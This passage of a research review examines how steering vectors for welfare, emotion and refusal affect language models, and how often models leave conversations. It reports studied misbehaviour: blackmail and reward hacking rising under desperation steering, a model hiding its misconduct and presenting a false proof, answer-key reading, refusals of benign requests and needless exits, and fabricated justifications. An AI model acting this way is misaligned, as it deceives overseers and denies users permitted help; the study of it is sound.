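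After training, Han and colleagues took the average activation on routes ending at the reward and subtracted the average on all other routes. They did the same for the penalty. The resulting reward and punishment vectors were nearly opposite. Han explains in a discussion of *How's it going?* that they remained nearly opposite when the baseline was only the routes ending on a neutral tile. Without neutral routes, the vectors would have been exact opposites by definition, because a − b is always the opposite of b − a.

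Steering along the punishment vector made the models report more negative states, doubt their answers, backtrack repeatedly in their reasoning and refuse more. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) specifies that these were refusals of benign prompts. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also worked in models that had never seen the maze, so maze training must have drawn on an existing axis. The results held when the researchers swapped the rewarded and punished emoji. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, reports that they also largely held when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers.

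Han and colleagues interpret the axis as functional welfare, an estimate of how well things are going relative to the model's goals. As evidence, they report that activations lay nearer the reward end when the model answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly, even when its confidence was similar. The maze result is better evidence for a common cause than the persona result, because the maze was not designed to involve refusal or doubt.

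The evidence linking the welfare axis to refusal may concern only one kind of refusal. The punishment vector makes words for failure and impossibility more likely, so the model may have declined harmless requests because it represented them as beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues found that such refusals partly persist after a safety direction is ablated. To connect the welfare axis with refusals of harm, researchers would have to steer along it while the model responds to harmful requests, and check whether the model cites danger or inability when it refuses.

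### Desperation and what emotion probes can miss

Sofroniew and colleagues found an emotional direction that affects harm-avoidance. They recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations on stories about 171 emotions, and built each emotion's vector by subtracting the average for the other emotions. They then steered the model in a simulated company where it could blackmail someone. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22 to 72 per cent, and that steering the other way reduced it to zero.

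Jhaveri and colleagues attribute the same rise to desperation alone. They add that reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored, rose from 5 to 70 per cent. The difference between the accounts matters because steering against calm can increase reward hacking without any added desperation. Peiris (2026) points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that steering against calm left the model visibly agitated, whereas steering towards desperation increased reward hacking with no visible sign of distress.

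Steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced the blackmail, so negative emotion in general doesn't explain it. Something more specific to desperation seems to affect both harm-avoidance and reward hacking. Peiris argues that this may be a representation of a situation, such as having few options left and no legitimate way to succeed, rather than an emotion. The desperation vector might pick up this representation because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering along the vector would then change behaviour through a correlated feature.

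Peiris finds some support for this in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's safety tests. When the model couldn't complete a task, its desperation signal rose, then dropped once it found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. In one case, signals for hope and satisfaction rose while the model presented an incorrect proof. In tests of destructive actions, positive emotion vectors made such actions more common. Negative ones made them rarer, as did a vector for perfectionism, which is a trait rather than an emotion. Paranoia and perfectionism may both lead the model to treat the situation as calling for care.

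These findings don't rule out emotions, which also change with a person's circumstances and can rest on mistakes. A stronger objection is that the probes cover only a limited set of dimensions. The researchers chose the 171 emotions in advance, and 171 vectors can span at most 171 dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, the probes would miss at least 2,133 of the residual stream's 2,304 dimensions. Those dimensions might contain little of importance, but the probes can't be used to check. Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features for concealment and manipulation to analyse episodes in which Mythos Preview hid its own misconduct, but published no emotion readings for them. Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on these episodes. If the probe readings stayed flat while the concealment features were active, something outside the labelled emotions would be driving the behaviour.

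Williams raises the related problem that the model uses the same vectors for its own emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters, so a desperation signal could be a belief about someone's state or part of a role. The common-cause account can hold even if the model isn't desperate itself, as long as the vector is part of the cause, which the steering result supports.

### Shared cause or disturbed model

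When strong steering changes several behaviours at once, the behaviours may share a cause, or the steering may have disturbed the whole model. Tagliabue and colleagues used random directions to check for such disturbance. The persona study used a random direction only in its ablations, so it didn't measure how many refusals a random vector of equal length would have stopped. Lu and colleagues compared steered models with unsteered ones. Han and colleagues treat the swapped emoji as their most important control for the welfare axis. They also compared their vectors with ones extracted in the same way before maze training. The accounts of the desperation result compare desperation with other emotions.

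Some of the results are still hard to attribute to general damage. Reversing the steering should not reverse the effects of damage, yet the reward and punishment vectors had opposite effects, and blackmail rose or fell with the direction of steering. Llama gave many incoherent or off-topic replies to harmful requests under persona steering, but it answered all 50 ordinary test questions coherently.

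Lu and colleagues also tested a gentler intervention, which changes the activation only when its component along the Assistant axis falls below a threshold τ:

h′ = h + max(τ − v̂·h, 0)v̂

If τ is 5, a component of 2 is raised to 5 and a component of 7 is unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, this method cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. The settings were chosen using these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic, but if the method had disrupted the models, their ability scores would have fallen.

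Adding a vector can give a misleading result even if it doesn't damage the model, because the vector may combine separate components. Suppose refusal depends on the first coordinate of an activation and harm-avoidance on the second. Adding (−3, −3) weakens both, although they share no coordinate. Comparing the vector with random directions wouldn't reveal this, because few would contain both components. Subtracting the refusal component from the vector would be a better check. If harm-avoidance still changed and refusal no longer did, the vector probably contained two separate influences. If both still changed, a common cause would be more likely.

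Jhaveri and colleagues avoided the problem by not steering the model. They repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, and its frustration rose on several measures. It also broke rules more often, and the rate at which it read an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Rejection may have given it a reason to look for the answers, but the conversation history can't be the whole explanation, because a version fine-tuned on the model's own narrated solutions showed less frustration and broke fewer rules after the same history. The fine-tuning could have reduced frustration and rule-breaking separately, and Jhaveri and colleagues call the results preliminary.

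None of the persona, welfare or desperation experiments measured exit. Tagliabue and colleagues did, and the pain direction barely changed it. Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AI Wellbeing*, report that models try to end bad experiences when given the chance, which suggests that some negative state could contribute to exit. Williams argues that a state that functions like displeasure should make a model stop or withdraw from what it is doing, and finds little evidence so far that the emotion vectors do this. Giving a model a way to leave while steering it along the welfare axis would directly test whether a negative state contributes to exit. Repeating the test in a refusal-ablated version of the model would show whether any effect depends on refusal.

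## How often models leave conversations, and whether leaving follows refusing

A model can refuse in any conversation, but it can leave only if a developer or experimenter gives it a way to. How often it leaves therefore depends on how they describe the option and when they offer it, as well as on what the user does. Anthropic has let some models leave since 2025, but most of what researchers know about exit rates comes from Ensign and colleagues, who offered an exit to a wide range of models and compared exits with refusals.

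### Exit in deployed products

Microsoft's Bing Chat could end conversations well before Anthropic's models could. According to Ensign and colleagues, either an automated classifier ended the conversation or the model did, following an instruction to stop when a user became confrontational. Users complained that this happened too often. In Auren, a personal-growth app built on Claude, the model can block a user permanently or for a period it chooses.

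In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps. According to *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the main reason was AI welfare, though the company was highly uncertain whether models have interests that matter morally. In tests before its release, Opus 4 had shown what looked like distress when users sought harmful content, and it tended to end such conversations in simulations. It did so mainly when users persisted after it had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them.

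Claude may end a conversation only if the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts at redirection have failed. Anthropic also tells it not to leave when users might be about to harm themselves or others. According to Ensign and colleagues, the instructions for Opus 4 also require the model to give a warning first. Users can't send new messages in a conversation that Claude has ended, but they can immediately start another, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

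Wojcik (2026) reports in *Calling Claude a clanker probably won't cost you your account* that by November 2026, Claude models could end conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code lists a tool that ends the session after sustained abuse, or when the user asks to end it and confirms. Wojcik found no mention of a similar ability for the API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software.

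Anthropic's *Usage Policy* now bans "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, a change the company announced in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Wojcik quotes the company as saying that exit will remain the main means of enforcement. A user can be cruel without asking for anything harmful, so a model may leave a conversation when it has nothing to refuse.

It is unclear how often Claude leaves conversations, and *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that Anthropic has published no figures. When a journalist writing The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* tried to get Claude to leave, it kept chatting. Even good figures would be weak evidence on whether exit depends on refusal, because Claude is instructed to try redirecting the user first. If it left only after several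 refusals, it might simply be following its instructions.

### Three ways of offering an exit

Ensign and colleagues offered models an exit without the last-resort rule, using three methods.

| Method | How the model leaves | When it learns of the option | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Calls a tool | Before the conversation | Works only in models trained to use tools |
| String | Writes a set phrase | Before the conversation | Models may find it unfamiliar |
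| Inserted question | Chooses one of two emoji | After each reply | The order of the options affects the answer |

The researchers insert the question into the user's turn and remove it once the model has answered. They use it to invite the model to leave if it has felt disrespected, upset or uncomfortable, or would just prefer to. The standard descriptions of the tool and the string mention only a preference for a new interaction, not feelings. The researchers avoided the phrase "end the conversation" in case it discouraged models from leaving, but exit rates rose for some models and methods when they tried it.

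In all three methods, the model was told, truthfully, that its choice wouldn't affect the current conversation. The experiments therefore recorded, in effect, a preference for leaving, though not every model's behavior reflected this. Qwen 2.5 7B sometimes called the tool repeatedly. In one conversation it made 13 calls, noted that none had worked, and then wrote the story the user had asked for. Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, often noted in its reasoning that the tool would have no effect.

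A tool call may also be a way of refusing. Ensign and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 7B a tool that produced a random word, to test whether merely having a tool changed the results. The model used it to avoid answering, and wrote that a random word would let it sidestep the request without giving unwanted details. A model may likewise use an exit tool to decline a request, without any preference for leaving.

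### Exit rates in real conversations

Ensign and colleagues used two collections of conversations between people and OpenAI's chat models to estimate how often models would leave real users. WildChat contains about 410,000 conversations in English, of which they used a quarter, and ShareGPT contains 95,000. Three open models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 2B and GLM-4 32B) wrote a new reply to every user message, given the original conversation up to that point. The researchers calculated the share of conversations in which the model chose to leave at least once.

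Models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, the method and the collection the conversations came from. Counting by conversation makes sense because a real exit would end the conversation, but longer conversations give a model more chances to leave. A model with a 1 per cent chance of leaving after each message would leave almost 10 per cent of ten-message conversations.

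These rates are probably too high, for two reasons. First, a different model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. When Ensign and colleagues tested this separately, placing a reply from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the conversation raised exit rates by up to four times. GPT-4 usually refused in the same short sentence, and other models often left after seeing it. GPT-3.5's replies were much more varied but had a similar effect, so this result isn't good evidence that refusal leads to exit. The researchers don't have a good explanation for the effect.

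Second, the inserted question produced false exits. A model that had been translating or rephrasing a user's messages sometimes treated the question as more text to translate or rephrase. If the user had asked for a summary but forgotten to include the document, the model sometimes mistook the question for the document. Of Qwen's 8,319 exits from WildChat conversations, 1,852 (22 per cent) were mistakes of these kinds.

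With both corrections, Ensign and colleagues estimate exit rates of 0.06 to 7 per cent. This range is very rough. The largest increase they saw was fourfold, so dividing every rate by four probably corrects too much. The figure for false exits comes from one model and applies only to the inserted question. The 7 per cent figure also seems slightly high on their own assumptions, since removing false exits from 32 per cent leaves 25 per cent, and a quarter of that is about 6 per cent. The true rates for these three models probably lie between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

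### BailBench

Real conversations were less useful for comparing many models, because many of those that Qwen left concerned sexual content and 728 were about fish dying from farts, probably all from one user. Ensign and colleagues therefore built a new set of prompts called BailBench. They sorted the situations that led to exit into categories and added categories of harm from an existing safety test. The model DeepSeek R1 wrote ten prompts for each of the 163 categories, and the researchers edited them. Of the 1,630 prompts, 1,460 are about harm.

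Each model responded to every prompt ten times with each method. The median exit rate was 1.7 per cent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 per cent for Anthropic's and 3.9 per cent for open-weight models. Safety-trained models refuse most openly harmful requests, so on a test where nine in ten prompts are about harm, they must refuse and stay in the conversation far more often than they leave.

BailBench can't be used to predict how often a deployed model would leave. Every prompt is a single message, so the set excludes persistent requests and users who become more hostile, which are the cases Anthropic's feature is meant for. The researchers also concede that some prompts are comically evil. They wanted to prevent models from reading the requests charitably, but a model may respond differently to a user whose intentions are less obvious.

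### Why models leave

Models leave some conversations because of harmful requests or abuse. Other triggers are familiar from research on refusal. Some models leave when a user asks a text-only model for a picture, for example, or asks for medical advice that could expose the developer to legal claims.

Models sometimes leave conversations that contain little or nothing to refuse. Some leave when the user gives them a new name or insists on playing the assistant. They can also leave after a disgusting request, such as one to role-play finding a lunchbox that contains a six-month-old tuna sandwich, or when the topic is emotional, even if the user only wants to talk about writer's block.

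Models also leave after users correct them. When Ensign and colleagues asked Qwen why it had left one such conversation, its answer was that it had made a mistake and that leaving would stop the user from relying on further errors. They warn that such explanations can be unreliable. Still, harm recognition is unlikely to cause these exits unless the model represents its own mistakes as harmful to the user.

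Harm recognition could explain some of the exits labelled with other triggers. Ensign and colleagues propose that models sometimes leave role-play because they associate it with jailbreaks, many of which ask the model to play a character. If so, a model that leaves an innocent role-play has wrongly treated it as potentially harmful. We can't tell from a list of triggers how many internal causes exit has, because a model may represent requests similarly even when they look unrelated to a reader.

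The researchers also looked for requests that a model refuses without leaving the conversation. The best examples involved immediate danger to other people, such as a user who has planted a bomb in a crowded building and asks for help covering up the crime. The researchers suggest that the model stays because it might still persuade the user not to go through with it. Anthropic's exception for users at risk also keeps the model in the conversation, but in that case the model is following an instruction. The researchers adjusted their prompts until the model refused without leaving, so the examples show that this behaviour is possible but not how common it is.

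The bomb example counts against one simple account of exit, in which a model rates the harm in each conversation on a single scale, refuses when the rating exceeds, say, 3 and leaves when it exceeds 6. This would explain why models refuse far more often than they leave. But a bomb in a crowded building should rate higher than most requests on BailBench, so if the account were right, the model would leave. The account also implies that a model never leaves without refusing, which Ensign and colleagues tested.

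### Measuring exits without refusal

With the inserted question, researchers can observe no-refusal exits directly, because the model has already replied when the question arrives. With the tool or the string, the model may produce only the signal to leave, so there is no reply to classify. Ensign and colleagues therefore used an estimate:

no-refusal exit rate ≈ average over prompts of P(no refusal) × P(exit)

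They measured the first probability by giving the model the same prompts without the option to leave and running its replies through a trained refusal classifier. The second is the rate at which the model left when it had that option.

To estimate how often a model leaves without refusing, the non-refusal rate is multiplied by the leaving rate for each prompt, and the products are then averaged. Averaging the rates first can overstate the result. Suppose a model always refuses and always leaves on one prompt, and never does either on another. The products are 0 × 1 and 1 × 0, so the estimate is correctly zero. Multiplying the overall rates would give 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent, although the model never left without refusing.

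The estimate can still be wrong when a model's behaviour varies on the same prompt. If it refuses half the time and leaves half the time, the product is 25 per cent. The true figure could be zero, if the model leaves only when it would have refused, or 50 per cent, if it leaves only when it would have complied. The product is correct only if the two choices are independent for each prompt, and whether they are independent is part of what the researchers wanted to find out.

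The estimate also assumes that having an exit doesn't change how a model would otherwise respond. *AI Can Hang Up Now It Still Takes the Abuse* asks whether a model behaves differently once it has an exit, even before using it. If models refuse less when given an exit, refusal rates measured without one will be too high, and the estimate of no-refusal exits will be too low.

The measure also means something different for each method. When a model complies with a request and then answers that it would like to leave, the user still gets help. The user gets none when the model calls the exit tool and writes nothing, even if the estimate counts that as a no-refusal exit. The estimate is meant to count cases where the model would have complied if it had been unable to leave. Some of these exits may therefore be a substitute for refusal, as with the random-word tool.

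### How often models leave without refusing

In continuations of real conversations, Ensign and colleagues found exits without a refusal in 0 to 13 per cent of cases. On BailBench, the rate was below 2 per cent for most models and at most 10 per cent for nearly all.

The exception was Hermes 3 Llama 3.2 3B, with rates as high as 35 per cent. It seems to leave almost any conversation when asked whether it wants to. On 59 neutral prompts, it chose to leave 59 per cent of the time when that option came first and 11 per cent when it came second. A larger Hermes model with the same additional training did not behave this way, and the researchers suspect that something went wrong in training. These exits are weak evidence about refusal, since the model left whether or not there was anything to object to.

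The low rates on BailBench are weak evidence that models leave without refusing. If a model refuses a prompt 90 per cent of the time and leaves 10 per cent of the time, the estimated rate of leaving without refusing is 0.1 (leaving) × 0.1 (not refusing), or 1 per cent, even if every exit coincides with a refusal. Many prompts like this would produce an average in the range found for most models.

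The rates in real conversations are higher, but false exits may have inflated them. A model that is translating or rephrasing a text may mistake the inserted question for more of the text and seem to choose to leave. Models rarely refuse these tasks, so such false exits will usually count as no-refusal exits. If the 22 per cent of exits that were false remain in the data, they make up a larger share of no-refusal exits than of all exits.

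The exits after corrections and disgusting requests are more convincing because they are hard to interpret as refusals. Ensign and colleagues also found more exits without refusal in some jailbroken and refusal-ablated models, which refused less often. Together, these results make it unlikely that models leave only when they would also refuse, although the share of exits without refusal is uncertain.

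### Comparing models

Ensign and colleagues compared how often many models refuse and how often they leave on BailBench, and found no clear relationship between the two rates. If exit followed from refusal, one might expect models that refuse more to leave more. The comparison used the inserted question and averaged over both orders of the options.

The researchers used two statistical tests to look for a relationship between refusal rates and exit rates. Kendall's τ compares every pair of models to measure how consistently the one that refuses more also leaves more. Distance correlation can also detect relationships in which exit rates don't steadily rise or fall with refusal rates. Neither result was statistically significant. The researchers say that refusal rates don't appear to predict exit rates, but they also call the tests inconclusive. The second description is safer, because failing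 to detect a relationship doesn't show that there is none.

Even a clear relationship between refusal rates and exit rates across models would reveal little about what happens inside any one model. Suppose model A refuses 90 per cent of prompts and leaves on 2 per cent, while model B refuses 60 per cent and leaves on 10 per cent. Model A refuses more often and leaves less often, but both models might still leave only on prompts they refuse. Both rates could also rise together across models without the two behaviours being connected internally, because heavier safety training may increase each one separately.

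Comparing prompts within each model would be more useful. If a model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers it, researchers could check whether it leaves the conversation more often after refusing. The request would be the same in both cases, but the replies would differ, and the model might leave because of what it had just written.

### One exit behaviour or several

Ensign and colleagues conclude that refusal and exit overlap in when they occur but are distinct phenomena. The behavioural evidence supports this well, since models often refuse without leaving and sometimes leave when there is nothing to refuse. But it doesn't establish that the two have distinct internal representations. Two behaviours with different triggers can still depend on overlapping directions, or share harm recognition as one cause among several. The researchers leave open what happens inside a model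 when it leaves, and whether a single direction controls leaving.

The three exit methods also pose a problem because switching between them often changes which prompts a model leaves. Ensign and colleagues found this by comparing each model's probability of leaving on every prompt. Rewording a method mostly changed how often a model left, but not which kinds of prompt it left.

They suspected this was because the tool and the string appear in the system prompt, while the question appears in the user's turn. To test this, they moved the question to the system prompt and left only a short reminder in the conversation. If position were the whole explanation, the results should have resembled those for the tool and the string, but they differed from those for all three original setups. Warning the model that the question would come made little difference.

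Ensign and colleagues point out that people's preferences also change with the wording of a question, and they don't think the disagreement between methods affects their results. But it complicates the comparison with refusal. A model that calls an exit tool instead of replying may be declining the request, while one that answers an inserted question after replying may be giving an opinion of the conversation so far. Use of the tool could depend on the refusal direction even if the answer to the question didn't, just as different kinds of refusal respond differently to the same ablation. A researcher who finds an exit direction using the inserted question would therefore need to check whether it also affects the model's use of the tool.

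## What inside the model drives leaving

Behavioural tests can't show whether refusal and exit share a direction, so researchers have to intervene inside the model. The most direct attempt is *What drives LLM bail* (2026), a small forum study of Gemma 3 12B that one researcher wrote for an application to a research training programme. It concludes that exit and refusal are mechanistically distinct. Its experiments do separate the two, but much of the separation comes from how the researcher built and applied the directions.

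### Crossing refusal with exit

The researcher gave the model harmful requests from BailBench, let it reply, and then inserted a question from Ensign and colleagues that offered it an exit. Sampling each request ten times with the two options in each order produced 32,600 conversations. The researcher kept the about 16,000 cases in which the order made no difference and sorted them into four groups.

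| | Stayed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | A | B |
| Refused | C | D |

If each letter also stands for the group's average activation at layer 31, at the last token of the inserted question, the two directions are

exit direction = B − A

refusal direction = C − A

Steering along either one still changed both behaviours.

To get the double dissociation described earlier, the researcher searched a published sparse autoencoder for a feature that strongly affected exit but barely affected refusal, then subtracted that feature's component from the refusal direction.

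### What the separation establishes

Two behaviours can pass this test even if they are almost the same internally. Suppose a model's refusal score is its activation's component along (0.8, 0.6) and its exit score is the component along (0.6, 0.8). These directions have a cosine of 0.96, so nearly anything that makes the model refuse also makes it more likely to leave. Yet a step of length one along (−0.6, 0.8) raises the exit score by 0.28 without changing the refusal score, and a step of the same length along (0.8, −0.6) raises the refusal score by 0.28 without changing the exit score.

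A search through thousands of features for one that affects only exit may turn up a vector like (−0.6, 0.8). Finding one would show that refusal and exit don't depend on exactly the same direction, but they could still overlap heavily. The size of the feature's effect on exit would be better evidence of how much they overlap. In the example, a step along the exit readout raises the exit score by 1, more than three times as much as the step that leaves refusal unchanged. If the feature in Gemma were about as effective as the original exit direction at the same length, most of what controls exit would be independent of refusal.

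The timing of the steering also limits the result. The exit steering started too late to change the first reply, and the refusal steering stopped before the model chose whether to stay. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the refusal direction in making that choice.

The original exit direction could have changed refusals only if it was active during the first reply, so some of the early steering must have used different timing. If the researcher also tested the chosen feature with that timing, its weak effect on refusal is more informative than the final comparison.

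The mixed effects of the original directions suggest that refusal and exit overlap, but the construction could produce some of this too. Both directions subtract the same average, A. If A, B and C are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and have a cosine of 0.5, even if refusal and exit have nothing in common. Using all four groups would avoid this:

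exit direction = ½[(B − A) + (D − C)]

refusal direction = ½[(C − A) + (D − B)]

If all four averages are equally far apart, these two directions are perpendicular, so any overlap between them would have to come from the model.

Harm recognition could also explain some of the overlap. Group A probably contains the mildest requests, because the model neither refused them nor left. Both directions would then partly reflect how harmful the requests were, and *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* found that steering towards harmfulness can produce refusals. The overlap would be real, but it would come from the model's recognition of harm, which precedes both refusing and leaving. Comparing conversations that began with the same request, where the model left some and stayed in others, would remove this difference in harmfulness. The study sampled each request ten times, so it may already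 have the data for this comparison.

### Leaving and explaining

To interpret the exit feature, the researcher looked at the passages that activated it most in WildChat and the Pile, a large public collection of text. Most were explanatory prose, such as definitions, policy documents and answers to common questions. The feature had no obvious connection with discomfort, but these passages suggested that explaining might itself make the model leave.

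The researcher tested this without steering, by changing the instructions in the inserted question. In the standard version, explaining the choice was optional. Telling the model to give only its choice roughly halved the exit rate, and telling it to explain its reasoning before choosing more than doubled it. The researcher suggests that explaining makes the model more reflective, and that its safety training then makes it hard to justify continuing a harmful conversation.

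The effect is large, and it is a problem for anyone who uses exit rates to measure how much a model dislikes a conversation. But explaining may not be the cause. The stricter version also required the explanation to come before the choice, while the standard version let the model choose first. Writing any text about the request before choosing might have had the same effect. Asking the model to choose first and explain afterwards would separate these possibilities, as would asking it to explain something unrelated before it chooses.

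The instructions and the feature could also raise the exit rate independently. If the instructions work through the feature, ablating it while the model has to explain itself should bring the rate back down. Conversely, steering along a feature for explanatory prose may make the model write more explanation, which may then make it leave. Steering while the model can give only its choice would rule this out.

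The researcher also checked whether the feature makes the model attend to the earlier harmful request. In 50 samples, steering strongly in either direction changed the exit rate a lot, but the share of attention on the first exchange when the model made its choice stayed at about 23 to 24 per cent. The researcher concludes that the feature changes how the model processes the request rather than how much the model attends to it.

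This null result is weaker than it looks. The researcher steered at layer 31 but measured attention at layers 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, so only the last two could show a direct effect. Steering can change attention in the earlier layers only by changing the text that the model writes before it chooses.

Within the first exchange, about 99 per cent of the attention went to the user's request and 1 per cent to the model's own reply. This is weak evidence that leaving depends mainly on what the user asked rather than on whether the model refused, because the tokens of the inserted question come after the reply and can carry information about it. Ensign and colleagues also found that replacing a model's reply with another model's could greatly increase exits, so the reply must matter in some cases.

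### Reasons that a model gives for leaving

The researcher repeated the test, without steering, on Kimi K2-Thinking, a large open model that reasons in text before it answers. When the model left, it nearly always cited safety rules. The researcher ran the test thousands of times to find cases in which the model complied and then left, but found only a few. In one, the model had just written a revolutionary manifesto and reasoned that leaving would be "more thematically consistent". The model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested.

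When a model complies with a request and then leaves, refusal can't be the reason it left. Such cases are rare, which fits the low rates of no-refusal exit on BailBench. But their rarity is weak evidence that exit depends on refusal, because a model that refuses nearly every harmful request has few chances to comply and then leave. It would be more useful to compare exit rates between conversations where the model refused and those where it complied.

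The reasons a model gives may not have caused its choice. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines how two smaller reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. Before a model had written any reasoning, a probe could predict its decision with an AUC above 0.90 on both sets of test questions. The strongest steering reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction of steering.

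The models often made up a justification for the reversed decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen 3 4B to play a song when the only available tool controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. On one set of questions, two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen had invented facts or intentions that the user hadn't expressed.

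If exit works the same way, Kimi could be citing safety rules to justify a choice it had already made. Gemma exits more than twice as often when told to explain, which seems to count against this. But the instruction to explain is part of the inserted question, so it could shift the choice before the model writes anything. Probing for exit at the last token of the question, in all three versions, would show whether it does.

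### Leaving by calling a tool

*What drives LLM bail* tested only the inserted question. Tagliabue and colleagues also steered a model that could end a conversation, but the model left by naming a button, which is closer to answering a question than to calling a tool. To leave by tool, a model has to call a tool instead of replying in text and, if it has several, pick the right one. Researchers have found directions that affect both decisions, but not in experiments with exit tools.

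In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Qwen 3 8B, which opens a tool call with a special token. The first token of its output therefore shows whether it is calling a tool or replying in text. They built pairs of coding requests that differed only in the verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept the pairs in which only one verb led to a tool call. They then took the difference in mean activation between the requests that led to a tool call and those that didn't.

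Adding this vector at one layer made the model call a tool on every held-out request it had previously answered with text, and subtracting it stopped the call on every request that had previously produced one. With its length adjusted, the vector had the same effect with tools for web search, database queries and email. The effect was weaker in long conversations with many tools, where subtracting the vector stopped 37 per cent of calls and adding it produced calls on 70 per cent of turns that would otherwise have been text. Random vectors changed at most 1.5 per cent of these decisions.

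The standing instructions in the prompt give the model a tendency to call tools, and the vector mostly reflects suppression of that tendency. The average probability of a call was 0.85 with a neutral verb but 0.004 with a verb like "discuss", because such verbs activate features that suppress calls. When Gong and colleagues kept only the instructions on how to format a call, the model called a tool almost every time, whatever the verb. It made no calls in response to empty messages or unrelated questions.

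An exit tool comes with instructions of this kind, whereas the inserted question doesn't. Some exits by tool may therefore reflect a general readiness to call tools rather than a preference for leaving. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this idea. A similar direction, built using three tools, also strongly affected calls to six others. In Qwen 3 4B, steering along it raised the overall call rate from 7 to 82 per cent, while 90 to 100 per cent of the calls in each category still went to the appropriate tool. Whether the model calls a tool therefore seems largely separate from which tool it calls.

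An exit tool might not behave like other tools, though. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, the same group (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) found that running code, searching the web and asking the user a question had largely distinct internal signatures in five other models. Those models wrote plain-text headings instead of making standard tool calls, which may explain some of the difference. An exit tool is also unusual because it doesn't help with the user's task.

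In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between tools. They averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool, then steered the model along the difference between two of these averages. Across eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs, while random vectors switched at most 3 of 210.

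The revised version of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* attributes almost all of this effect in the last layer to one direction, the one that makes the first token of the tool's name more likely. An earlier abstract made the same claim without limiting it to the last layer. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of their steering direction that promotes the tools' names, the rest switched at most 2 of 210 pairs in the last layer. In the middle layers of the three models they examined closely, steering still made 92 to 100 per cent of its switches after the removal. So a model seems to represent part of the choice before it selects a name.

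Tool names still matter at the last layer. Steering there changed only the first token of the name, so it couldn't switch a call between two tools whose names both began with "get". Similarly, a direction that appears to control an exit tool might only promote the word "end". Renaming the tool and testing the direction again would show whether it does.

Leaving by tool may have components that answering a question lacks, but this is an inference, because no published study appears to have run any of these tests on an exit tool. If correct, it would help explain why Ensign and colleagues found that models leave different conversations under different exit methods. The inserted question would also have its own components, including the effect of explaining and the preference for whichever option comes first.

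### A cleaner test

A better experiment would ablate the refusal direction and the exit direction one at a time, and measure how often the model refuses and how often it leaves under all three exit methods. Each ablation would have to cover the whole conversation, so that it is active both when the model decides whether to refuse and when it decides whether to leave. Testing a few other directions would help explain the results.

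| Direction ablated | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Refusal, built from several samples of prompts | Whether exit needs the refusal direction |
| Exit, built separately for the tool, the string and the question | Whether refusal needs an exit direction, and whether the three kinds of exit share one |
| Tool-calling | How much exit by tool depends on readiness to call any tool |
| Harmfulness | Whether refusal and exit both depend on harm recognition |
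| Random directions and differences between unrelated topics | How much any disturbance changes both rates |

The last row needs both kinds of control because ablating a random direction changes an activation very little. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction carries on average 1/2,304 of an activation's squared length, or about 0.04 per cent, while a refusal direction can carry far more. Ablating the direction that separates cooking from sport, for example, would remove a more comparable amount without removing anything related to harm.

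Ablating a direction can also increase the behaviour it was meant to suppress. In their study of call rates, Chen and colleagues ablated the tool-calling direction in Gemma 4, and the call rate rose from 37 to 90 per cent. The model's average component along this direction was negative, so setting it to zero pushed the model towards calling. Similarly, if a model leaves when its component along the exit direction exceeds −1, and that component is usually around −4, ablation would set it to 0 and the model would always leave.

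One remedy is to set the component to its average in ordinary conversations. This isn't neutral either, since it removes the differences between conversations, and in Gemma 4 it raised the call rate to 61 per cent. Running both versions would show whether a result depends on the method.

The test conversations should be ones that the unedited model leaves fairly often. At a 5 per cent significance level, an experiment needs about 2,300 independent conversations per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in exits from 2 to 1 per cent, but only about 120 for a fall from 30 to 15 per cent. Repeated samples of one request aren't independent, so the numbers needed in practice would be higher.

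The researchers should report raw exit rates as well as exits without refusal. The estimate of no-refusal exits multiplies the exit rate by the non-refusal rate, so ablating refusal can raise it even if the model leaves just as often. For example, if the exit rate on a request stays at 10 per cent while the refusal rate falls from 90 to 10 per cent, the estimate rises from 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) to 9 per cent (0.1 × 0.9).

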